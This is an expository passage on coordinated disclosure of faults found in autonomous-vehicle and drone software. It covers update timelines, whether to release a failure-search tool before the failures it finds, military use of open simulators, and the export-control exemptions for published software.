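Vehicles also take time to update. Suppose a fault in shared driving software affects a company with 200 vehicles. The software's maintainers take 30 days to fix it, and the company takes another 21 days to validate the new version before installing it in weekly batches of 50 vehicles. The first vehicles get the fix on day 51 and the last on day 72. Publishing the details on day 0 would leave every vehicle exposed for at least seven weeks, while waiting until day 90 would leave none exposed unless someone else found the fault first.

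Some faults are in the hardware. If low sun blinds the shuttle's camera, a software update may not be enough, and replacing cameras takes longer. The company could still reduce the risk immediately by stopping service when the sun is low. Operators can take precautions like this only if somebody tells them about the fault, so keeping it completely secret until every vehicle has a new camera would be a mistake.

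### Releasing the method before the failures

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between immediate publication and silence. It usually works like this:

1. The person who finds a fault reports it privately to the maintainers, with enough evidence to reproduce it.
2. Both sides agree on a publication date.
3. The maintainers fix the fault, check the fix and tell users to update.
4. The finder publishes the details, and may do so after the deadline even if the maintainers haven't responded.

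The deadline gives maintainers a reason to act. For vehicles, it has to allow for validation and installation as well as programming.

Open software makes it harder to warn users privately about a fault, because anyone can download it without registering. Autoware's maintainers, for example, may not know that a small company runs their code in a hospital shuttle. The fix is also public, and attackers can often work out what was wrong by comparing the old code with the new, even if the maintainers say very little. They could therefore learn about the fault before the company has finished validating the update. A company that builds on open software should subscribe to the project's security notices and keep enough engineering time free to act on them.

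Researchers can publish a search method without publishing the failures it finds. The AST Toolbox, for example, works without a list of ways to crash a particular car. Researchers could release the algorithm immediately, demonstrate it on a toy system or a fault that developers have already fixed, and report other results only as totals. The most sensitive file is a scenario or random seed that reproduces an unfixed crash, because it lets an attacker skip the search. It is also the file the maintainers need most, so researchers should send it to them first.

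Withholding the failures a tool finds offers less protection when the tool takes few resources to run. If Liang and colleagues had released their tool without the list of flaws, other people could have run it on PX4 and found some of the same ones. In such cases, researchers could also delay the tool's release by a few weeks while the maintainers work on the flaws already found.

### Military use and export rules

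Defence agencies sometimes contribute to open simulators, as DARPA did indirectly when CARLA changed game engines. Armed forces can use these simulators like anyone else. Some of that use would be ordinary safety work, such as checking that a supply drone won't fall on soldiers.

An army could also search for ways to make an enemy's drone fail. Because it can capture drones and employ specialists, it could meet an attacker's three requirements more easily than a criminal could, and it depends less on free tools. A licence that banned military use would no longer be open source, and an enemy would probably ignore it.

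US export rules mostly exempt published software. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* (text current to 13 August 2026), unclassified software falls outside the Export Administration Regulations once it is publicly available without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. The exceptions are certain encryption software and machine-ready files for making a firearm or its frame or receiver. A failure-search tool would not normally fall under either exception, but a project that includes non-standard encryption may require an extra step, according to Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software*. The foundation adds that EU rules similarly exclude software "in the public domain" from certain controls.

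The US rule also treats algorithms and manuscripts as published when researchers send foreign co-authors or reviewers work that they intend to make public. This is useful in a field with a lot of international work. Liang and colleagues, for example, are at universities in China and the United States.

Centre Law Group's *Publication is not a Panacea* warns that publishing one algorithm doesn't exempt a project's other algorithms from export controls, and that the publisher can still break other export laws. A company that combined a public search tool with private missile-guidance software would still have to follow export rules for the guidance software.

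The exemption suits open release better than restricted release. If a developer gives a tool only to approved users who promise not to pass it on, the tool doesn't meet the condition of free redistribution, so the developer has to check whether the rules allow its export without a licence. Someone who privately sends a foreign manufacturer the technical details of an unfixed failure may have to make the same check.
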